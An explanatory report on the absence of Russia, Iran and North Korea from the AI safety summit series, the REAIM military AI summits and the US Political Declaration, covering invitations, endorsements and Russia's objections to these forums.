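# The absence of Russia, Iran and North Korea from AI safety summits and military AI declarations

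## What are the AI summits and military AI declarations, and what counts as being left out?

Since 2023 governments have met in two separate series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI). One covers the safety of the technology in general and began at Bletchley Park in England. The other covers its military use and began in The Hague, where the United States also presented its own declaration on military AI and asked other states to join. These efforts have produced political statements of principle. A government that endorses one puts its name to it without taking on any legal duty. Russia, Iran and North Korea are missing from most of these texts, for reasons that vary, but Russia and Iran both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. How much an absence matters depends partly on what the state would have taken on, and gained, by taking part.

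### The AI summit series

The British government held the first AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

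Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the first summit's text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about AI systems that act in ways people don't intend. They agreed to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and to write national policies to address them, which could differ from country to country. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to include more countries in the work. They set no deadline apart from a meeting in 2024, and they put no limit on any model.

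The countries agreed to the declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled most of the wording before the summit began. A government that wants to shape such a text probably has to take part in the weeks beforehand. The declaration lists the "countries represented" at Bletchley Park, so every country that attended also endorsed it. A country that had not attended could still join later, as New Zealand did on 23 October 2024.

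### The REAIM summits

REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts that the Netherlands announced the first summit at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then held regional consultations with other states, talks with industry and an expert workshop. South Korea co-hosted the summit. Until then, diplomats had mostly discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The two governments wanted a broader discussion, according to RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. Armed forces also use AI to sift intelligence, plan operations and run supply lines, and the talks on autonomous weapons covered little of this.

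About 2,000 people came to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Much of the programme was open panels, but the diplomacy took place on the second day, at a closed roundtable of 80 states. Just Security counted 57 states that supported the resulting document. So, unlike at Bletchley Park, a government could attend without endorsing the outcome.

The summit produced the REAIM Call to Action (2023), a list of 25 points. Its endorsers stressed that military AI must comply with international law, pledged to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies and exchange good practice. Most of the points start with a verb such as "recognise", "invite" or "encourage". The Dutch hosts also announced a Global Commission to clarify what responsible military AI would mean in practice (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

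The second summit, in Seoul, produced the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024), which 61 states supported according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry. It has 20 points and is more definite. The endorsers affirmed that responsibility can never pass to a machine and that humans must stay in control of every step critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They wanted safeguards to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI, without saying who those actors might be. (Russia objects to the word "responsible" itself.)

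The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, focused on procedure. The 28 points of the REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) include risk assessments before a system enters service, audit trails, incident reports and a named official in each government to coordinate the work. The document also sets out voluntary confidence-building measures, which are steps that make armed forces less likely to misread each other: sharing national policies, visiting each other's centres, and considering crisis-communication arrangements in case of unintended escalation. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of about 80 states signed at first. The host keeps the list open, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 signatories.

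### The Political Declaration

The United States used the summit in The Hague to launch its own declaration. The first version had 12 guidelines, and American officials said they would take comments from other states. By November 2023 the list was down to ten measures, which make up the current *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped draft it, and Chris Jenks, a military lawyer who did not, explain each measure in a commentary with the same title, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). They credit allies and partners as well as American staff with the result.

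The measures run from A to J. Under the first, states should see to it that their armed forces adopt the principles at all. The others are that states should:

- B: take steps such as legal reviews, so that they use military AI in line with their obligations under international law;
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, weapons among them;
- D: minimise unintended bias;
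- E: make sure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- F: use methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit;
- G: train users and commanders well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily;
- H: give every system an explicit, well-defined use;
- I: test systems rigorously throughout their life, and monitor those that go on learning;
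- J: build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

"Military AI" is broad here and includes payroll software as well as weapons, as Steene and Jenks point out. Endorsing states also agree to publicize their commitment, release appropriate information about how they carry it out, and keep meeting.

### What a state gets by joining

None of these texts is legally binding, and none provides for inspectors or penalties. Steene and Jenks state that the Political Declaration neither changes existing obligations nor adds new ones, and Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, described the Seoul document in the same terms. A state that hasn't endorsed these texts lacks the extra political promise, but it is still bound by the basic principles of the law of armed conflict, which are customary law and apply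 to every state.

A government that joins accepts a norm in public, which others can cite against it later, and gains a place in the follow-up work. That place may matter more than it sounds, because endorsing states may refine the Political Declaration's measures or add new ones, so members have a say over the next version. The State Department hosted their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, where they planned three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At least six countries took part without having endorsed the declaration, however, since the firm counted 54 endorsing states but participants from 60 countries.

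### Three kinds of absence

A state can be absent from a summit or declaration in different ways, and what anyone could do about it depends on the kind of absence.

A country is *uninvited* when the host refuses it a place. The clear example is Russia, which the organisers did not invite to the 2023 summit in The Hague, according to Just Security.

A state is *non-endorsing* when it could have endorsed a text but did not. China, for example, endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but did not support the Blueprint a year later.

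A country is *silent* when it is absent and neither side has given a reason. North Korea's absence from Bletchley Park looks like an example. North Korea is not among the countries represented, and the declaration does not explain any country's absence. "Silent" describes the evidence and leaves the motive open, so a single letter or interview could move a case into one of the other groups.

"Exclusion" fits only governments that were not invited, because the word implies that someone kept them out. A host can end that kind of absence by sending an invitation. An invitation won't help if a government has read the text and doesn't want it, and calling that government excluded attributes its own decision to the host.

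A state can be both uninvited and non-endorsing at the same event. The Dutch and South Korean hosts did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague, yet the last point of the Call to Action invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join the endorsers. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, also said "We invite all states to join us", in remarks quoted by TechSpot. On paper, then, Russia was uninvited to the summit but free to endorse both texts, and it endorsed neither. It is less clear whether Washington would have welcomed a Russian endorsement. An offer to sign a finished document is also worth less than a part in writing it, so these invitations do not quite make up for Russia's exclusion from the summit.

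### The consensus rule and the UN bodies

Outside the summits, governments discuss military AI in several bodies connected with the United Nations, where a state's leverage depends on how the body makes decisions. Under a *consensus rule*, any one member can block a proposal or bargain for weaker wording, even if every other member is in favour.

The *GGE on LAWS* is a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 non-binding principles. States that have not joined the convention can follow the talks as observers. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that the chair held a separate consultation for observers in January 2026. *Russia and the United States block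 legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Løvold's account is sympathetic to the states that wanted a treaty.

The *First Committee* of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. Every member state has a vote and none has a veto, so a government that opposes a resolution can be outvoted, although resolutions are non-binding recommendations. On the committee's advice, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A second passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) noted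 in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that these were the first talks on the subject under UN auspices.

The UN Disarmament Commission also includes all member states, but it only gives advice and decides by consensus. One of its working groups spent part of 2025 on emerging technologies. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission's three-year cycle ended in 2026 without agreed recommendations.

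### Breadth, depth, robust and brittle

The *breadth* of an agreement is the number of states it covers. For the REAIM texts, that number rose from 57 to 61, then fell to 45.

*Depth* is how far an agreement changes what its members would otherwise do. It is harder to measure and can differ between members. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles and give an existing Pentagon directive as an example of the senior-level review in measure C. Much of the Political Declaration therefore describes what the United States was already doing, so its depth for that country is close to zero. For a state whose armed forces have no such reviews, the same ten measures could mean years of work. Depth also depends on money, and RSIS argued that the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out.

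An agreement is *robust* if its members keep to it under pressure, including pressure from outsiders, the states that have not joined. It is *brittle* if they leave or ignore it once an outsider gains from not being bound by it. Suppose that proper testing delays a new targeting system by six months, and that a rival outside the agreement fields a similar system untested. The agreement is robust in that respect if the members finish their tests anyway, and brittle if they cut the tests short to catch up. The governments in The Hague anticipated this pressure in the Call to Action, where they recognised that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

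Any judgement of an agreement's robustness has to consider its depth, since an agreement that requires nothing of its members will survive almost any pressure. Robustness is also hard to observe under the present texts, because members can stop complying without formally withdrawing and the audits in measure F are for a state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks say plainly that outsiders have no right to see the documentation. If an endorsing state quietly dropped its tests, other governments might have no way of telling.

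## Which of them were Russia, Iran and North Korea absent from, and why?

None of the three governments had endorsed any of these texts before February 2026. The reason for an absence is reasonably clear in only two cases, the first two REAIM summits, whose hosts did not invite Russia because it had invaded Ukraine. No host is known to have explained the other absences, and there is often no evidence of whether the country was invited. Hosts usually publish which countries signed but seldom which ones they invited.

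### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the guests in terms general enough to fit almost any list. They would be "a small number of countries", academics, companies and civil society groups that had already done some thinking about the risks.

Most of the public argument concerned China. Relations between London and Beijing were poor at the time, partly because the police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The Independent reported that the government invited China anyway because of its status as a technology superpower. Some members of Rishi Sunak's party objected. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) reports that Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider.

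 She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

Sunak answered the critics in a speech at the Royal Society a week before the summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports that he acknowledged some people wanted China left out, but said a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Matt Clifford, his representative on AI, made a similar argument in an article that PoliticsHome quoted, writing that the conversation had to be global and so had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences".

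That argument would justify inviting any leading AI power, however bad its relations with Britain, but it's unclear whether Russia qualified as one. Russian companies such as Yandex and Sber had built large language models by 2023, though few people would have ranked them with the American and Chinese ones. Britain could have excluded Russia on capability alone, but capability can't have been the only test, since Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines attended. Ukraine attended too, and the British government, which was arming Ukraine, probably did not want a Russian delegation there.

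The war therefore seems the likelier reason, as it was in The Hague nine months earlier, but Britain is not known to have said so. A few days before the summit, Sunak's spokesman told reporters, "I'm not going to get into the ins and outs of invite lists", according to The Independent. The story was mainly about Western leaders who might not attend (Kamala Harris was coming in place of Joe Biden), so his refusal is not evidence about Russia either way.

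There is even less evidence about why Iran and North Korea were absent. Neither had anything like a frontier AI industry, and both were under heavy Western sanctions. Either fact might explain it. All three states count as silent at Bletchley Park.

### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement on the second day. China took part in the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement.

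Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. The leaders' session included little more than the G7 group of rich democracies, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Nearly every other country was absent too, so the absence of these three needs little explanation. The ministers were a broader group, much like the one at Bletchley Park, and Britain was again a host. Russia was probably absent for the same reasons as in 2023, although neither host is known to have given any.

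France invited a much wider group to the summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which it chaired with India. More than 100 countries sent representatives. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain attended but refused to sign.

The three states are also missing from the Paris list, and there is no known French statement about them. The size of the gathering makes a shortage of seats a less likely explanation for their absence, but it doesn't show whether France left them out or they stayed away.

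### New Delhi, where Russia and Iran endorsed

A year later, Russia and Iran were both among the endorsers. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and China also endorsed, as did Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, and Israel, which had exchanged missile strikes with Iran the previous June.

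Press reports give lower totals, mainly because countries kept joining. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out. A list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 entries. Colombia and Costa Rica are on the ministry's list but not the embassy's. Russia and Iran are on both, so they were not among the last to join.

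A government did not need a large delegation to endorse the declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported that more than 100 countries attended, but quoted a participant who found that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration.

Endorsers of the declaration commit to very little. They "take note of" a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They recognise a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The declaration also refers to guiding principles on retraining workers and energy-efficient systems. The text describes all of these as voluntary.

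The endorsers recognise that security is important and refer to "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not mention armed forces, weapons or the dangers that worried the countries at Bletchley Park, such as the misuse of biotechnology.

Russia and Iran could therefore endorse it without changing any policy. Their endorsements do show that neither government avoids AI declarations on principle, and that Western governments, including some that were arming Ukraine, would endorse a text alongside Russia if the text was mild enough.

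As far as is known, India hasn't said why the two were included, but the reasons are easy to guess. India buys Russian oil and weapons, and it belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, along with Russia and Iran. India had also built the summit around sharing the benefits of AI, and a long list of endorsers suited that theme.

North Korea did not endorse the declaration. India has diplomatic relations with Pyongyang and could have invited it, but no public evidence indicates that India did so or that it decided not to.

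### The Hague: Russia left out, China invited

The evidence is better for the military summits. A week before the first REAIM summit, AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported that Russia had not been invited "over the invasion of Ukraine". AFP did not attribute this reason to a named official, but its report drew on a briefing by Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, so the explanation probably came from the hosts.

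Although the Netherlands was leaving Russia out, Hoekstra also cited Russia's war against Ukraine to show why the subject was urgent, telling the journalists that AI was already in use there.

Dutch officials said they had invited China because it was a key player in technology and AI. Sunak gave much the same reason later that year. The Dutch could have made a similar case for Russia, which had one of the world's largest armed forces and was using AI in battle, but they evidently gave more weight to its invasion of Ukraine.

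The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) confirms the count of 57 endorsers. Courthouse News reported that 20 other countries attended but had not signed by the end, for reasons that were unclear at the time. The Call to Action remains the only REAIM text that both the United States and China have endorsed.

Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the Dutch list of endorsers of the Call to Action, though some encyclopedia entries wrongly include Russia.

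The list extends beyond Western allies. It includes Iraq, Yemen, Serbia, Zimbabwe and Palestine, but not India, Israel or even Ukraine. A country's absence is therefore weak evidence that it was hostile to the text or that the hosts excluded it.

### Seoul: Russia left out again, China declines

South Korea, like the Netherlands before it, did not invite Russia to its summit in September 2024. The Korea Times's *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that this was the second time in a row Russia had not been invited, amid international condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) gave the invasion as the direct reason. Neither report quotes a South Korean official on the reason, but the two agree with each other and with the reports from The Hague.

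South Korea may not have made the decision alone. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain were co-hosts, an arrangement meant to keep any one country from dominating the discussion. It is not clear how the hosts divided up the invitations.

Attendance counts differ slightly. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) gives 96 countries, but the 61 it lists as endorsing the Blueprint for Action and the 30 it lists as not endorsing it total only 91. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) refers to "over 90 states" at the ministers' roundtable, which could be those 91. The other five may have attended the summit but not the roundtable.

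China was the most prominent of the 30, having endorsed the Call to Action the year before. India and Israel also attended and declined. In one of the two explanations the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gives for China's change of mind, some observers suspected that China wanted to compete with the United States in military AI without restrictions, especially because American export controls were limiting its supply of advanced chips.

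The other explanation, which has more evidence, is that China preferred to work through its own initiatives and the United Nations. At the roundtable, China pointed to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which it had launched in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. The suspicion that China wanted a free hand may also be right, but it rests on what outsiders inferred.

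The Blueprint's firmer wording may also have mattered. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned at the time that "going too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, took the refusals calmly. "We will never have the whole world on board", he told Reuters, as carried by DW.

North Korea's absence from a defence conference in Seoul is unsurprising, since the two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty and Kim Jong Un had called the South his country's principal enemy that January. However, the hosts made no known statement about North Korea or Iran.

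### A Coruña: nobody has said who was invited

It is unclear whether Spain invited Russia to the third REAIM summit, in February 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS* says that Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries, but does not name them. The United Nations has 193 members, so Spain must have left out at least 30. Russia, Iran and North Korea may have been among them. Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an account of the summit in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, doesn't mention any of the three.

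Spain also expected companies, civil society groups and think tanks "from the invited countries" to take part, so if Russia was not invited, Russian engineers and researchers probably had less chance of attending.

Only about half of the 160 invited countries came, so most of the countries that stayed away must have been invited. Revista Española de Defensa counted 85 delegations, and *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives "more than 80", including international organisations. The number of countries was therefore probably a little below the 85 reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026).

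The United States and China both declined to endorse the Pathways to Action, and support fell well short of the level in Seoul.

The membership has changed more than the totals suggest. Of the 57 states that endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, only 33 are on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list. The 24 that are missing include the United States, China, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The last four are NATO members that border Russia, but fear of Russia does not clearly explain their absence, because Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and are on the list.

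In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the REAIM text, but Russia did not. In 2026 the United States and China did not endorse that year's text either, so Russia's absence was no longer the obvious gap in the REAIM process.

No public evidence shows that any host of the three REAIM summits invited Iran or decided to leave it out. Iran does not appear on any list of endorsers.

### The Political Declaration: open to everyone

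The United States invited all states to join its declaration, so Russia, Iran and North Korea were formally free to endorse it, but none of them has.

Support grew quickly in the first year. Kamala Harris, then vice president, initially spoke of 31 nations. On 13 November 2023 the State Department announced that 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. Nine days later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave the total as 47 states. The total was 54 by the first plenary in March 2024, and the State Department's list included 58 by late November of that year.

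Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* noted in November 2023 that China, Russia and North Korea had not joined. Wang observed that many of the countries that had joined were American partners and allies in Europe and Asia. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were due to chair the working groups, according to Akin Gump. Every country was invited, but the group that formed was roughly the one Washington might have picked. An open invitation was evidently not enough to persuade countries that distrusted the United States.

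The declaration's status under Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, is unclear. The text has no procedure for leaving, so an administration that had lost interest wouldn't need to announce anything. The best evidence, though indirect, is that in A Coruña the United States refused to endorse a voluntary text on much the same subject. That refusal did not cancel its earlier endorsement of the declaration, but the follow-up would be hard to sustain if the Americans lost interest.

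### The Paris declaration on human control

At the February 2025 AI summit, France launched a separate military text, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems. Its endorsers promised not to leave life-and-death decisions to weapons that operate entirely outside human control. About 25 states endorsed it at the time, far fewer than had supported the REAIM texts.

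Russia, Iran and North Korea did not endorse this text, and France is not known to have explained their absence. Their absence was not unusual, since the text had few endorsers and most of the countries at the main summit didn't endorse it either.

### The next summits

Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, reports that it will be the first in Africa and will focus on putting responsible AI into practice, partly by helping governments strengthen their institutions. There is no public list of invitations. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit, from which Russia was left out, and has endorsed the Pathways to Action. This ties it to the existing REAIM group but doesn't commit it to inviting the same countries.

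The guest list for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 is also unknown. Leaving out Russia or Iran would be awkward for Switzerland, because both endorsed the declaration of the previous summit in the series. Kenya does not have this problem, because neither country has endorsed a REAIM text.

### Event by event

The table gives each state's position at the event, even where the text stayed open for later endorsement. "None known" means the host has made no known public statement about any of the three.

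| Event | Attending | Endorsing | Russia | Iran | North Korea | Host's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | 80 states at the roundtable | 57 | Uninvited | Silent | Silent | Russia: invasion of Ukraine, according to press reports. Others: none known |
| Political Declaration, from February 2023 | No summit; 60 countries at the 2024 plenary | 46 in November 2023, 54 in March 2024, 58 in November 2024 | Non-endorsing | Non-endorsing | Non-endorsing | The United States invited all states |
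| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Silent | Silent | Silent | None known |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at the leaders' session; more at the ministers' | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Silent | Silent | Silent | None known |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 96 countries | 61 | Uninvited | Silent | Silent | Russia: invasion of Ukraine, according to press reports. Others: none known |
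| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission | Silent | Silent | Silent | None known |
| Paris declaration on human control, February 2025 | No separate count | About 25 | Silent | Silent | Silent | None known |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | About 85 delegations | 35 at the close, 45 later | Silent; invitation unclear | Silent; invitation unclear | Silent; invitation unclear | None known; Spain invited 160 countries without naming them |
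| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Endorsed | Endorsed | Silent | None known |

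## What do the three governments say about being left out?

Russia has complained about the summits several times and in some detail. Iran has objected to AI rules made by a few countries, but without mentioning the summits. There is no known North Korean statement about the summits. The Russian and Iranian evidence comes mostly from papers and speeches written for the United Nations, so it shows what the two governments want others to hear, and their private reasons may differ.

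### Russia's complaint

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Thirty-one states and the EU replied in time for his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

In its reply, Russia called the summits on "responsible" military AI destructive and said that "a group of Western States" organised them. South Korea, Singapore and Kenya have all hosted or co-hosted them, so "Western" is a loose description. Russia made the same criticism of "summits on AI in general", which at that point meant Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. It argued that these events and their documents ignored the views of some of the parties concerned, and so could not be a basis for further work.

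Those few words are the closest Russia is known to have come to an official view of the AI summit series. The foreign ministry has made no known statement specifically about the Bletchley Park or Paris summits, or about the REAIM summit in A Coruña. The ministry's board met to discuss AI in December 2025, but it gave special attention to two new UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025).

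Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, about a year after it had called such summits destructive. Anna Abramova, an academic at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, also took part in the summit, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Takes Part in the International India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

In June 2026 Russia submitted a working paper to the UN's informal talks on military AI in Geneva. The paper criticised REAIM but, unlike Russia's 2025 reply, left out the AI summit series. Its focus on military AI does not by itself explain the omission, because the 2025 reply was also about military AI. Russia may have become less critical of the general summits after it endorsed the text of one.

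Russia had not softened towards REAIM. It wrote that the summits were meant to replace real talks between governments, and that a "narrow circle" would agree on standards and then impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions".

Russian diplomats had been saying this for some time. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the First Committee on 27 October that states were reaching arrangements "behind closed doors" and would then ask the world to approve them formally. He also objected to reports by expert bodies, which he called biased. He didn't name the bodies, but he may have meant the Global Commission that the Dutch hosts had announced at the first REAIM summit.

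### Is the complaint about procedure fair?

Russia makes two complaints, which its papers tend not to separate. One is about who takes part and how they reach a decision. The other is about what the rules should require and whether any new ones are needed.

Russia's procedural complaint is partly exaggerated. Vorontsov said the discussions took place without the "overwhelming majority" of UN members. More than half were missing from the roundtable in The Hague, but about half attended the summit in Seoul. Russia also complained that major developers of AI weapons were missing, but the United States and China attended both summits, and Russia itself was the most conspicuous absentee.

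"Behind closed doors" is fairer, since the roundtable in The Hague was closed and an uninvited country had little chance to influence the wording.

The fear that REAIM's ideas would spread also has some basis. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, later sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI. But "impose" is too strong a word for non-binding texts, and Russia could and did vote against the resolution.

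### Who decides what is "responsible"?

Russia's main substantive objection is that no one has established who judges whether a country's use of military AI is responsible, or by what criteria. In the June 2026 working paper, it predicted that the standards would give their authors "complete freedom of action" and hold back technology in countries they considered "undesirable".

At present, the answer to Russia's question is that each government judges for itself whether it is responsible. Neither the REAIM texts nor the Political Declaration creates a body that could declare Russia irresponsible. But the 2024 Blueprint calls for keeping dangerous military AI away from "irresponsible actors", and a government already under Western sanctions could easily suspect that it was one of them. Russia's working paper also warns against "discriminatory export control mechanisms".

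Russia's claim that the countries writing the rules would be completely free is less convincing, since the texts ask endorsers to restrain themselves. A milder version of the argument is more convincing, because the Political Declaration largely follows existing American practice and so requires less change from the United States than it might from others.

On the engineering, Russia is closer to the declaration than its tone suggests. Its 2025 reply recommended:

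- tests at every stage of a system's life, including in realistic conditions;
- training for operators;
- continuous monitoring by an operator, who can abort a mission;
- protection against unauthorised access.

The first three resemble the Political Declaration's measures on testing, training and the ability to switch a system off. Russia also accepts that states should review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, but points out that the article doesn't oblige them to publish the results.

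There are also real disagreements. Russia doesn't want "traceability" or "explainability" in the discussion because it considers such terms subjective and without legal meaning. That would make it hard to agree on anything like the declaration's measure on auditable methods. Russia rejects "reliability" for the same reason, although it recommends making systems more reliable. It seems to accept reliability as a goal for its own engineers but not as a standard that other governments could hold it to.

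Human control is another example. Russia says that people must remain in control of AI weapons and are responsible for decisions to use force, much as the REAIM texts do. But it leaves each state to decide what form control takes, and says that control need not be direct. Limits on the types of target, the area or the duration of an attack would count as control. On that view, a weapon could perhaps choose its own targets within a set area, with nobody approving each strike, and still be under human control.

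Russia sees military benefits in removing people from some of these decisions. In 2025 it argued that AI weapons could reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, physical or mental state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Other states, by contrast, are concerned that AI would leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning, according to the United Nations report.

### Does Russia need new rules at all?

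In 2025 Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on AI weapons, because existing international law already applied to them in full. The endorsers of the REAIM texts also agree that military AI must comply with international law. The dispute is over whether existing law is specific enough to guide an officer deciding how much testing a targeting system needs, or whether a human must approve each target.

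Russia wants governments to study how existing law applies before they consider new rules. It also wants them to agree on terms, including a definition of AI, and considers talks on bans and restrictions premature until they do. Scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists would all have to understand the definition in the same way, and it would have to allow for future technology without hindering progress. A group that works by consensus could spend years on this first step. A ban on something undefined is hard to obey, but treaties have often settled their definitions during the negotiation.

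The word "responsible" may matter less to Russia than its papers suggest. In cybersecurity, Russia accepts rules of "responsible state behaviour", which governments worked out through the UN. In May 2026 Russia and China said they adhered to these rules, according to *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence* in fromcyberia, a newsletter on Russian cyber policy. In earlier years they had stressed the need to develop the rules further. The Russian foreign ministry has also accused Ukraine of flagrantly violating them.

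Russia can therefore accept a standard of responsibility, and use it against an opponent, when it helped write the standard. This suggests that some of its objection to the substance of REAIM is really about who wrote its documents.

### The forums Russia prefers

Russia has said where it would rather discuss military AI. The forums it rejects include the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-country body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties. An open-ended working group is a temporary UN group that any member state can join.

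| Forum | Who can take part | How it decides | Russia's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS | Members of one weapons convention; other states can observe | Consensus | The best forum; should continue after 2026 |
| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus; gives advice only | "Ideally suited" to agreeing on principles and recommendations |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 countries | Consensus | No; a new topic would make a stalled forum worse |
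| New open-ended working group | All UN members | States would have to agree on the rules | No; they would have to negotiate how it works, and the UN is short of money |
| REAIM summits | Countries the host invites | Each country chooses whether to endorse the text | Destructive |

Wide participation does not seem to be Russia's only aim, since it prefers the GGE, where only members of the convention are full participants, to the General Assembly, which includes all UN members. On 24 October 2025, Vorontsov told the First Committee that moving the subject to other forums, "including the UN", would be counterproductive.

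Both of the bodies Russia favours work by consensus, so Russia could block any text it disliked. Russia says consensus protects every country because decisions take account of each member's interests, and that this makes them more effective. It has a point, because a rule that all the main military powers have accepted is more likely to influence how they fight. But a government that sees no need for new restrictions can also use consensus to prevent them.

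The consensus rule can't fully explain Russia's choice of forum, because the Conference on Disarmament also works by consensus. Russia's stated reason for avoiding the conference is plausible, since it has been deadlocked for most of the past three decades. But the Disarmament Commission isn't a much better prospect, because its latest cycle also ended without agreement.

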